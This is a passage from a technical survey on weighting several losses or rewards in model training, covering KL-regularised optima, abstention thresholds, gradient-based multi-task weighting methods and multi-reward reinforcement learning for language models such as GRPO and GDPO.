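The probability ratio between two answers therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their weighted rewards, and β sets how steeply. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely. Answer A earns a reward of 1 for correctness and 0 for honesty, and answer B earns the reverse. With weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.4 on honesty, A's weighted reward is 0.2 higher. At β = 0.1, the ratio of A to B is e² ≈ 7.4, or an 88/12 split. At β = 0.02, it is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and the split is nearly 100/0.

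| Weights (correctness, honesty) | Share of answer A at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 55% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 60% | 88% | above 99.99% |
| 0.70, 0.30 | 69% | 98% | above 99.99% |

Only the ratios wᵢ/β enter the formula, so multiplying every reward weight by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A developer who tunes the weights and then changes β therefore also changes the trade-off.

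The trained model's behaviour also depends on the reference model. If the reference model gives answer B 99 times as often as answer A, A's weighted reward must exceed B's by β ln 99 for the trained model to give both equally often. That difference is 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.09 at β = 0.02. Honest admissions that are rare in the reference model may therefore stay rare even under weights that seem to favour them strongly.

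Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use the formula to combine separately trained models. If πᵢ is the best policy for reward i alone, with the same β and reference model, and the weights add up to 1, then the best policy for the weighted sum is proportional to

π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · … · πₘ^wₘ

A product of policies can make a compromise answer much more likely than an average of them would. Suppose a third answer, C, scores 0.6 on both goals, and the reference model gives all three answers equal probability. At β = 0.1, the policy trained only on correctness produces A 98 per cent of the time and C 2 per cent, while the policy trained only on honesty produces B 98 per cent of the time and C 2 per cent. Choosing between these two policies at random would produce C 2 per cent of the time. The best policy for equal weights produces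 C 58 per cent of the time, because A and B each have a tiny probability under one of the two policies.

### When β is small

A training run may end far from the optimum that the formula describes. *PoEM* (2026), which predicts the results of reinforcement learning from existing policies, gives the resulting shortfall in the penalised objective as β times the KL divergence of the current policy from π\*. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and β = 0.02, a model that stays at its original 50/50 split falls only 0.09 short of the best objective value, although the optimum is nearly 100/0. Behaviour may therefore still have a large change to make when the reward curve has almost levelled off.

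A small β also tends to reduce the variety of outputs. π\* keeps the reference model's proportions among answers with equal reward, so the penalty does not make them equally likely. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings, such as a weak penalty with equal rewards for all correct answers, tend to define a target concentrated on few outputs.

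*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a cause that the formula leaves out: a network may be unable to represent π\*. Training is then limited to the policies that the network can represent. Suppose one of them passes a checker 98 per cent of the time at a KL divergence of 0.5, and another passes 99 per cent of the time at a divergence of 5 because it repeats a few safe outputs. Their objective values are 0.98 − 0.5β and 0.99 − 5β, so the repetitive policy scores higher once β is below about 0.002. The paper presents this mechanism as a qualitative prediction and gives no general threshold for β.

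*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward. According to the paper, a KL penalty only counteracts the collapse and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the two-answer example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would then give a 60/40 split, which is probably what many people expect from a weighted sum.

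### When a model should answer and when it should abstain

Weights also determine how sure a model should be before it answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, a method for training language models to admit ignorance, score a model as

w₁ × (share correct) + w₂ × (share of abstentions) − w₃ × (share wrong)

Suppose a model has a probability p of being right on a question. Answering earns pw₁ − (1 − p)w₃ on average, and abstaining earns w₂. Answering is better when

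p > (w₂ + w₃)/(w₁ + w₃)

| Right answer (w₁) | Abstention (w₂) | Wrong answer (−w₃) | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

The first two rows reward only accuracy, so even a wild guess scores better than abstaining. Wei and colleagues use the fourth row by default. The fifth row gives half a mark for abstaining and no penalty for errors. It has the same threshold as the fourth because its rewards are the same ones shifted and rescaled. GRPO standardises rewards, which removes the shift and the rescaling, so the two rows produce identical advantages.

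The same rule applies to a sum of separate rewards. Suppose the correctness reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the honesty reward is 0 for a wrong answer stated as fact and 1 otherwise. A right answer scores the sum of both weights, an abstention scores the honesty weight, and a wrong answer scores 0. The model should therefore answer when its chance of being right is above honesty's share of the total weight. If correctness has a weight of 0.6 and honesty 0.4, that threshold is 40 per cent.

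The threshold results from comparing sampled outputs, and training never computes p. GRPO gives an abstention a positive advantage when w₂ exceeds the group's average reward, which happens exactly when the share of right answers among the group's attempts is below the threshold. Take eight outputs under the default scores, one of them an abstention. Training makes the abstention more probable if three of the other seven are right and four wrong, but less probable if four are right and three wrong. Wei and colleagues say that abstention is penalised in every group that contains an abstention and at least one right answer, but by their own formula this holds only if right answers outnumber wrong ones.

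They also consider a group with no right answer, made up of one abstention and one wrong answer. If the reward is −1 for everything except a right answer, both outputs get an advantage of zero. The three-way reward gives the abstention an advantage of 0.71 and the wrong answer −0.71.

In practice, a KL penalty replaces the rule's sharp threshold with a gradual change. At p = 0.6 under the default scores, answering earns 0.2 more than abstaining, so at β = 0.1 a model that was originally equally likely to answer or abstain should answer 88 per cent of the time. To follow the rule, the model also has to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. If it can't tell two kinds of question apart, and gets 90 per cent of one kind and 20 per cent of the other right, it can only learn one policy for both.

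### Effective weight in gradient descent and Adam

The exchange rates and formulas above describe where training should end. During training, a term's influence depends on its effective weight. In plain gradient descent, term i adds a vector of length wᵢ‖∇Lᵢ‖ to the update (before the learning rate is applied), where ‖∇Lᵢ‖ is the length of its gradient. With equal weights, a term with a gradient of length 2 adds a vector four times as long as a term with a gradient of length 0.5.

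The terms also affect each other. *APEX* (2026), a paper on training image generators with several rewards, works out how much one small step changes each objective. Written for losses, with gᵢ for the length of gradient i and φ for the angle between two gradients, the formula for two terms is

fall in L₁ ≈ η( w₁g₁² + w₂g₁g₂ cos φ )

The first part comes from the term's own gradient and the second from the other term's gradient. When the gradients conflict, cos φ is negative and the second part works against the first. For example, if the correctness gradient has length 2, the honesty gradient has length 0.5, cos φ = −0.5 and both weights are 1, one step lowers the correctness loss by 3.5η and raises the honesty loss by 0.25η. In this example, the honesty loss falls only if honesty has more than twice the weight of correctness. A developer who sees the honesty loss rise at equal weights might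 conclude that the two goals are incompatible, when a larger honesty weight could lower both losses.

Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Adam keeps a running average m of the parameter's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the parameter by about

η · m/√v

Multiplying all the weights by the same factor multiplies both m and √v by that factor, so the step stays almost the same, apart from the effects of a tiny constant in the denominator and any limit on gradient size. The ratios between the weights still matter because they determine the direction of the summed gradient. Because the step size stays roughly constant, raising one weight reduces the influence of the other terms.

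Adam's scaling has two less obvious effects. First, if only one term acts on a parameter, that term's weight cancels out. In a network with a separate output layer for each task, the weights therefore have almost no effect on the output layers and influence mainly the parameters that the tasks share. Second, a noisy term can slow down the others even if its gradient averages zero. Suppose the correctness loss gives a parameter a steady gradient of 1, and the policy-gradient term adds noise with mean zero and standard deviation 3. Then √v rises from 1 to about 3.2, and the steady term moves the parameter less than a third as fast.

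### Effective weight when rewards are added

When a developer adds rewards and then standardises the sum, as GRPO does by default, the spread of each reward acts as a further weight. Let sᵢ be the standard deviation of reward i among the outputs to one prompt, and suppose the rewards are independent. The variance of the sum is Σ wⱼ²sⱼ², and the covariance of reward i with the sum is wᵢsᵢ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between reward i and the total:

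correlation = wᵢsᵢ / √( Σ wⱼ²sⱼ² )

Standardising doesn't change a correlation, so this is also the correlation between the reward and the advantage used in training. Suppose a correctness reward of 0 or 1 has a spread of 0.5 and an honesty score has a spread of 2. With equal weights, the spread of the total is √(0.25 + 4) = 2.06, so the correlations are 0.24 for correctness and 0.97 for honesty. A right answer gets an average advantage of just 0.24. To give both rewards the same influence, the developer would have to weight correctness four times as heavily as honesty.

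Rewards are often not independent. Suppose the two in this example have a correlation of −0.5, perhaps because cautious answers that leave the problem unsolved get higher honesty scores. The correlation between correctness and the total is then −0.28. Correct answers have below-average advantages, so training makes them less probable on average, even though the two rewards have equal positive weights.

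*APEX* calls the dominance of high-spread rewards "variance hijacking" and offers some evidence for it. The researchers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 on four equally weighted rewards: legible text, human preference, image quality and aesthetics. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.88, while the aesthetic score rose only from 5.39 to 5.51. When they standardised each reward separately and changed the weights during training, text accuracy reached 0.83 and the aesthetic score 5.92. With the changing weights but without the separate standardising, the visual scores stagnated over the first 400 steps, which supports their explanation. However, each result comes from a single run. The text reward also had consistently large gradients, so its spread may not be the only cause.

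### Why a hard reward can vanish

A reward of 0 or 1 has a spread of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate. The spread is largest when p is 50 per cent. The next table pairs a correctness reward of this kind with an independent honesty reward that has a spread of 0.5, again at equal weights.

| Success rate | Spread of the correctness reward | Correlation of correctness with the total | Correlation of honesty with the total |
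|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0% | 0 | none | 1.00 |

The two rewards have equal influence on prompts of medium difficulty, and honesty dominates on hard ones. In the last row, every sampled output fails, so correctness contributes the same amount to every total. Subtracting the mean removes that contribution, so even a weight of 1,000 on correctness would have no effect.

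These percentages are long-run averages, but each group is small. With a success rate of 1 per cent and 16 outputs per prompt, only 15 per cent of groups contain a success. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, fewer than 2 per cent do. Most groups therefore contain no information on how to solve the problem. If correctness is the only reward, standardising makes a rare success count heavily. One right answer among 16 gets an advantage of 3.75, and each wrong one gets −0.25.

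When every output in a group fails, standardising scales up an easier reward, such as the honesty reward, until it accounts for the whole advantage, however small its weight. The developer may want this if the reward favours admitting failure, but it is harmful if the reward favours something that makes success less likely.

*Decomposer*, the project on turning symbolic music into programs, ran into a related problem. The original model seldom wrote a program that ran, so the rewards for faithful and readable code were sparse and unstable. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning to this model, it produced short lists of notes that ran but captured almost none of the music, and the reward levelled off early at a low value. They therefore trained the model on example programs first.

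A reward with more levels can also restore a signal. Wei and colleagues looked for questions beyond a model's knowledge by sampling 256 answers to each question and marking the questions for which no answer was correct. A correctness reward alone gives every answer to such a question the same score, so it provides no signal. The three-way reward scores abstentions and errors differently, so it provides a signal if the model sometimes abstains. If all its outputs are confident errors, they all score −1 and there is again no signal.

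### Goals that the sum leaves out

A goal that the developer never wrote down has a weight of exactly zero, unlike a hard reward, which at least appears in the sum. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens to unwritten goals. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and an agent optimises an objective that includes only J of them, where J < L. A constraint limits how much of all L attributes the world can contain at once.

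Their first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the objective, and score higher. This happens even if the agent has no preference against the omitted attribute.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The person values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. To put numbers on this, suppose that the system starts at 1 for each of these two and 7 for each of the others, and that no attribute can fall below zero. Total utility is then 16. As optimisation shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, utility first rises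 to 20, where all four attributes equal 5, so someone who checked the results at that point would see only improvement. Utility then falls to 14.1, where revenue and engagement quality are 7.07 each and the other two are zero.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. The result rests on these assumptions:

- The person's utility rises with every attribute, and every attribute uses up some of the shared resource.
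- Pushing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Gains in one attribute can't compensate for unlimited losses in another.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains.
- The agent optimises its objective completely, and the objective never changes.

Language-model training only partly meets these assumptions. Correctness and an omitted quality such as honesty need not compete for a resource, and a KL penalty prevents complete optimisation. The formula for π\* implies that an omitted quality has the same average under π\* as under π₀ if it is statistically independent of the reward among the reference model's outputs to a prompt. The average falls if higher-reward outputs tend to have less of the quality. Suppose half of a reference model's answers are right, and that 40 per cent of the right ones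 and 80 per cent of the wrong ones report honestly how the model found them, so overall honesty is 60 per cent. Training on correctness alone moves overall honesty towards 40 per cent, even though no term in the loss penalises honesty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to make the agent keep every omitted attribute constant. Any gain on a suitable objective is then a real gain, but the agent has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to revise the objective as the world changes. An attribute's sensitivity here is roughly the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. An objective made of the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement for a while, if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. At the best possible state, all sensitivities are equal, which is the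 exchange-rate condition in another form. Combining the two remedies reaches that state, under further assumptions about the shapes of the utility and the constraint.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend the worry to objectives that score outcomes and have errors other than omissions. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind causes catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the optimal policy, and that maximising an arbitrary objective is far worse than deploying an untrained agent. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces value.

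Marklund and colleagues count the bits that a designer must convey in an objective, which may combine unit tests, human feedback and written principles. By this measure, choosing one weight from 100 candidates conveys at most about 6.6 bits. If the terms of the objective omit something important, a weight sweep therefore adds very little of the missing information.

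## Experiments in supervised learning: fixed weights against adjusted ones

A model's behaviour is hard to predict from fixed loss weights, so many researchers have used methods that adjust the weights during training. Most of their experiments come from multi-task learning, in which one network makes several predictions from the same input. For example, it may estimate the distance to every point in a street photograph and name the object there. The tasks share most of the network (the encoder), but each usually has its own output layers and adds its own term to the loss.

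### Methods that adjust the weights

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, objected to hand-set weights on practical grounds. Performance depended heavily on the weights, each trial could take days, and the best weight changed with the unit of measurement. Their method, uncertainty weighting, treats each task's error as noise with a standard deviation σ, which the network learns along with its other parameters. For two tasks with squared-error losses, the objective is

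L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/(2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

A noisy task gets a large σ and therefore a small weight. Without the logarithms, σ would grow without limit and every weight would fall to zero. For a given loss L, the best σ² equals L, so the weight becomes 1/(2L). If a developer measures depth in centimetres instead of metres, the squared error grows by a factor of 10,000 and the weight shrinks by the same factor. The weights therefore correct for differences in units, but the formula doesn't account for which task the developer considers more important.

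In one experiment, fixed weights gave depth errors between 0.573 and 0.664 pixels, and learned weights gave 0.533. But all runs used the same learning rate, and learned weights can grow during training, which makes the update steps larger. This may account for part of the gain.

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, argued that a task with large gradients can keep the others from learning. In their simplest example, two tasks differ mainly in the scale of their outputs, which is 100 times larger for one of them. With equal weights, that task suppresses the other. GradNorm corrects such imbalances at every training step:

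1. It measures the length of each term's weighted gradient, usually on the last layer that the tasks share, and averages these lengths.
2. It divides each loss by its starting value and then by the average of these ratios. The result, r, is above 1 for a task that has learned slowly.
3. It gives each term a target length, the average length times r^α. The developer chooses α.
4. It moves the weights so that the gradients approach their target lengths, and rescales the weights to add up to the number of tasks.

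Suppose the correctness loss has fallen to 50 per cent of its starting value and the honesty loss to 90 per cent. Then r is 0.71 for correctness and 1.29 for honesty. With α = 1.5, GradNorm raises the honesty weight until the honesty gradient is about 2.4 times as long as the correctness gradient. With α = 0, it makes the two equally long. The method has trouble with a task that cannot improve, because it tends to keep raising that task's weight. Chen and colleagues saw this happen with two tasks on a dataset of faces.

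They also trained networks on 90,000 images of rooms. A third version kept its weights fixed at the averages from a GradNorm run.

| Weights | Depth error (m) | Room-corner error | Surface-angle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.658 | 8.39 | 0.155 |
| GradNorm | 0.629 | 7.73 | 0.139 |
| Fixed at GradNorm's averages | 0.638 | 7.69 | 0.137 |

The fixed averages did slightly better than GradNorm on two of the three tasks, so most of the gain over equal weights came from finding better weights rather than from changing them during training. Chen and colleagues also trained 100 networks with random fixed weights. None matched GradNorm, though they compared all the networks after only 15,000 of the usual 80,000 steps.

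### Methods that adjust the direction of the update

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, made a stronger claim, that minimising a weighted sum is valid only if the tasks do not compete. This goes too far, since on a convex front a weighted sum reaches every trade-off between competing tasks. They adapted MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, to deep networks. At each step, MGDA looks for non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. For two tasks, the weight on the first is

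a = (∇L₂ − ∇L₁)·∇L₂ / ‖∇L₁ − ∇L₂‖²

cut off at 0 and 1. If the shortest combination has length zero, the network is at a Pareto-stationary point, where no direction lowers every loss to first order, and MGDA stops. Otherwise, a small step along the combined gradient lowers every loss.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced PCGrad, which acts only on gradient conflict. It computes the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients. If the cosine is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

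∇L₁ ← ∇L₁ − (∇L₁·∇L₂ / ‖∇L₂‖²) ∇L₂

It then adds the results. The argument against a plain sum is that conflicting gradients slow training severely when they also differ greatly in length and the loss surface curves sharply.

With more than two tasks, PCGrad makes these corrections in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which introduced the rival method CAGrad, notes that the random order is important for good results, and takes this as a sign that removing the conflicting part may not always be right. It also objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes convergence hard to prove beyond two tasks. CAGrad's objective at each step is to search near the average gradient for the update that most helps the task that would improve least.

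The next table shows three of the methods applied to the gradients used earlier, where the correctness gradient has length 2, the honesty gradient has length 0.5 and the cosine between them is −0.5. The weights in each row add up to 2, η is the learning rate, and GradNorm uses α = 0.

| Method | Weight on correctness | Weight on honesty | Change in correctness loss | Change in honesty loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
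| Equal weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | −3.50η | +0.25η |
| PCGrad | 0.55 | 1.45 | −1.45η | −0.09η |
| GradNorm | 0.40 | 1.60 | −0.80η | −0.20η |
| MGDA | 0.29 | 1.71 | −0.29η | −0.29η |

Each adjusted method lowers both losses by taking the same step as a weighted sum with a larger honesty weight. If the weights barely change between steps, the whole run will resemble one with fixed weights.

### The challenges of 2022

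Two papers in 2022 argued that developers could do without these methods. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared the simplest sum, in which every weight is 1, with MGDA, PCGrad and several other methods, including one that draws random weights at every step. The benchmarks were Multi-MNIST (two overlapping digits), CelebA (40 attributes of celebrity faces), Cityscapes (depth and object type in street scenes) and a set of robot-control tasks for reinforcement learning.

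Kurin and colleagues trained the plain sum with the usual protections against overfitting, which occurs when a network fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new inputs. These included weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and stopping at the best validation score. On CelebA they tuned the weight decay of each method over three values. No method consistently beat the plain sum. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum on CelebA, and on 50 robot tasks a run with the plain sum took 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA needed more than a week. The claim of equal performance is based on overlapping confidence intervals, from only three runs per method on CelebA, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage.

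Kurin and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that the specialised methods act partly as regularisation, meaning anything that reduces overfitting. Without dropout and weight decay on CelebA, the plain sum overfitted early and the other methods overfitted later, much as the plain sum does with weight decay. MGDA can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, including many where the sum of the losses could still fall, and it ended with a higher training loss than the plain sum. With more than two tasks, PCGrad amounts to multiplying the losses by partly random factors, and such noise can also reduce overfitting.

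Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared the methods with tuned fixed weights. They trained models to translate from English into French and one other language, and set the weights by varying each language's share of the training data. For each language pair, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine mixtures and six learning rates. They also tuned the learning rates of MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad and two other methods, and tried six values of α for GradNorm.

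For French with Chinese and French with German, every method that adjusted the weights ended up on the same trade-off front as the sweep of fixed weights. In most runs, the adjusted weights barely changed. The result was different for French with Romanian, because the Romanian dataset had only 610,000 examples, compared with 41 million for French. One fixed mixture, roughly 30 and 70 per cent, was best for both languages on new text. The methods that adjusted the weights ended up with nearly equal weights and did clearly worse, which counts against the idea that they regularise well.

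Training a larger model would also have been a better use of the extra computing time that the adjusted methods needed. Computing a separate gradient for each task cut the base model's speed from about 12 training steps per second to 5. A model four times as deep, trained on a weighted sum, ran at a similar speed and had lower losses in both languages.

Xin and colleagues suspect that poorly tuned baselines explain many of the gains in earlier papers. Published average errors on CelebA range from 8.25 to 10.82 per cent for MGDA and from 8.71 to 9.99 per cent for a plain weighted sum, so which method does better depends on the paper. They also simulated researchers who each try only three learning rates. The choice of those three rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as the random seed did. Repeating a run with new seeds therefore doesn't show that a new method is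 better.

On Cityscapes, where the object-type loss is about ten times the depth loss, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights adequate, but most of the best networks in Xin and colleagues' sweep were trained with an object-type weight below 0.2. The difference may come from how the two groups chose their networks. Kurin and colleagues could pick a different point in training for each measure, so no single network had to do well on both tasks. The sweep is the more relevant test for a developer who will deploy one network.

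### Harder benchmarks in 2025

In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, Gama and Grassi (2025) suspected that the earlier benchmarks were too easy. They compared 16 training methods, including equal weights, on a task in which the network classifies one digit and redraws another. They then tested the most promising methods on a three-task version of Cityscapes with 19 object classes, and on QM9, where a network predicts 11 properties of small molecules. The table shows the average change in performance compared with a separate network for each task, so higher numbers are better.

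| Benchmark | Tasks | Equal weights | Other fixed weights | Best adjusted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Cityscapes | 3 | −5.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| QM9 | 11 | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did much worse than the best adjusted method, but other fixed weights came close to it. Gama and Grassi found those weights by averaging the ones that CAGrad and two similar adjusted methods had used late in training, when the weights had largely settled, not by hand or by a sweep.

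Results with fixed weights also varied widely between runs. On QM9, repeated runs with one set of fixed weights gave results from about −50 to −95 per cent, so a developer who trains only once could get an unusually poor result. For the figure in the table, Gama and Grassi used weights from another run, which had a lower learning rate. Even the best method on QM9 performed far worse than separate networks, so neither fixed nor adjusted weights prevented the drop in performance from sharing one network.

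To find out what makes equal weights fail, they made Cityscapes harder in steps and compared equal weights with IMTL, a weight-adjusting method that Kurin and colleagues had also tested. A smaller encoder made little difference. A gap between the two methods appeared when a third task was added and widened when the number of object classes rose from 7 to 19.

Gama and Grassi attribute the gap to interference between tasks, which they measure by the average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient. It was about 0.7 on the Cityscapes versions where equal weights kept up with adjusted ones, 0.45 on the harder versions and 0.3 on QM9. However, this measure falls as the number of tasks grows. If K gradients are equally long and at right angles, each has a cosine of 1/√K with their mean, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.30 for 11, the number in QM9. Unrelated tasks would therefore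 produce about the value found on QM9, so that value is not in itself evidence of conflict.

### The cost of finding good weights

At the speed that Xin and colleagues report for their base model, one French and Chinese run takes about 13 hours. Two positive weights that add up to 1 in steps of 0.1 allow 9 combinations, so a sweep with six learning rates needs 54 runs, or about 29 days on the same hardware. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of loss terms. Four weights allow 84, which raises the sweep to 504 runs, or about 270 days.

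In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) tried to find good fixed weights within a single run. They first trained networks on Cityscapes with 19 sets of fixed weights and measured what the successful sets had in common. Good weights made the tasks' gradients similar in length and their losses similar in size. They also gave a low condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix of weighted gradients. This ratio is high when one gradient is much longer than the rest or when the gradients are nearly parallel or opposed.

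AutoScale searches for loss weights during the first 20 per cent of training. It divides this phase into windows of 50 steps and records the gradients and losses in each. At the end of a window, it computes the weights that would have given the best value of a chosen measure, such as the condition number, and uses them in the next window. After the search, it averages the weights from the last ten windows and keeps these averages fixed for the rest of the run.

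The table shows the average change relative to separate networks. The sign is reversed from the paper so that higher is again better. AutoScale uses the condition number here.

| Dataset | Equal weights | AutoScale | Best other adjusted method | Best of 20 fixed weightings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuScenes (driving, 2 tasks) | −1.1% | 0.4% | −0.6% | 0.4% |
| Cityscapes (3 tasks) | −10.6% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
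| NYUv2 (rooms, 3 tasks) | −1.0% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 6.7% |

AutoScale comes close to the searched weights with a single run, though each step is 18 per cent slower on NuScenes. Avoiding repeated runs matters because one run on that dataset takes 156 hours, so 20 take 130 days. But another adjusted method scored higher than AutoScale on two of the three datasets. The last column also has an advantage, because the best of 20 attempts tends to look good partly by luck.

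Balanced gradients are a sensible target when all tasks matter equally, as they do in these benchmarks. A developer who wants one term to count for much more than another would need a different target, and AutoScale has no method for deriving it.

### Why concave fronts have not been a problem

The success of fixed weights seems to contradict the geometry of concave fronts, where a weighted sum sends training to one of the ends but MGDA can stop in between. In the one-parameter example with L₁ = sin θ and L₂ = cos θ, the two gradients point in opposite directions at every angle between 0° and 90°, so MGDA stops wherever it starts. A run that begins at 40° stays at that fairly balanced point, though no fixed weight could keep it there. Hu and colleagues saw MGDA reach such a region in their small robotics network. In the translation models, MGDA found no trade-offs that the sweep had missed,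 as it might have if their front were concave.

One possible answer is that large networks can fit all tasks at once, so little of the Pareto front remains. Gama and Grassi suggest that this may explain their results. This explanation fits the translation experiments poorly, because Xin and colleagues deliberately chose a small model to make the languages compete. The training losses showed a clear trade-off, and the weight sweep still traced it. Deeper models did better, which confirms that the base model lacked capacity.

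The small number of tasks may better explain why fixed weights matched adjusted ones, since in the linear networks Hu and colleagues studied, a weighted sum can miss part of the Pareto front only with three or more tasks. The translation experiments and the older version of Cityscapes have two tasks each. QM9 has 11, and fixed weights still matched the best adjusted method there, but only on an average over all the properties.

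That average may hide the problem. If a benchmark scores each network by the mean of its losses, the best possible network by definition minimises an equally weighted sum, whatever the shape of the front. On the concave front from the theory section, the benchmark would rank the lopsided networks first. Real benchmarks use measures other than the training loss and test on new data, so the argument holds only approximately. Still, such a benchmark does little to reward solutions that a weighted sum cannot reach.

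This objection does not apply to the translation experiments, because Xin and colleagues plotted the two languages' losses separately. The simplest reading of their plots is that those fronts are convex or nearly so. Nobody has mapped the front for many tasks in a comparable way, and nobody is likely to, because a sweep would take so much compute.

### Tasks that oppose each other by design

An average can also hide poor performance on a single task. In Gama and Grassi's digit experiment, equal weights lowered performance by 1 per cent on classification and 17 per cent on redrawing, an average of 9 per cent. In Yang and colleagues' Cityscapes experiment, MGDA labelled object types slightly better than a separate network did, but its error in separating individual objects was 68 per cent higher. Few developers would accept a comparable loss of honesty for a small gain in correctness.

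Almost all of this evidence comes from images and translation, with a little from chemistry and robotics. The tasks compete for the network's capacity, but a correct answer to one rarely rules out a correct answer to another. For example, a network can both name an object and measure its distance. But a reward and a KL penalty conflict at any model size. Gama and Grassi left out reinforcement learning and language tasks, and considered only tasks of equal importance. Xin and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold in reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues did test reinforcement learning, but on robot tasks where one policy has to succeed in different situations, rather than tasks where one output gets two conflicting scores.

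## Experiments with several rewards in language-model reinforcement learning

In the supervised experiments, well-chosen fixed weights usually matched methods that adjust the weights during training. Xin and colleagues left open whether this also holds in reinforcement learning. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on two or more rewards at once and compared ways of combining them. The most detailed experiments come from Liu and colleagues, who introduced GDPO in January 2026.

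### How GRPO and GDPO combine rewards

GRPO adds the rewards of each output and then standardises the totals, whereas GDPO standardises each reward before adding. In the earlier example with two outputs, GRPO gives the same advantages for totals of 0 and 2 as for totals of 0 and 1, because doubling the difference also doubles the standard deviation. With two rewards that are each 0 or 1, there are six possible pairs of totals, but GRPO gives no signal when the totals are equal and a signal of the same size whenever they differ. GDPO gives larger advantages for totals of 0 and 2 than for 0 and 1. Its final step standardises across the whole batch, and some runs failed to converge without it.

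In a group of two, standardising the rewards before adding them affects only how much one prompt counts relative to others. In larger groups, GDPO can also rank outputs differently. A right answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. GDPO gives a higher advantage to the output that meets the requirement whose reward varies less within the group. This is the requirement that nearly all or nearly none of the outputs meet.

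Liu and colleagues also argue that GDPO recovers a signal when three outputs each have a total reward of 1, for example because the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other. This is true only if the rewards have unequal weights. At equal weights, the standardised values (0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second) cancel exactly.

### Tool calling

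In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, using 4,000 examples. The format reward was 0 or 1. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched a reference. Each run took 100 steps, with four outputs per question. The table gives scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use, averaged over five runs.

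| Model size | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

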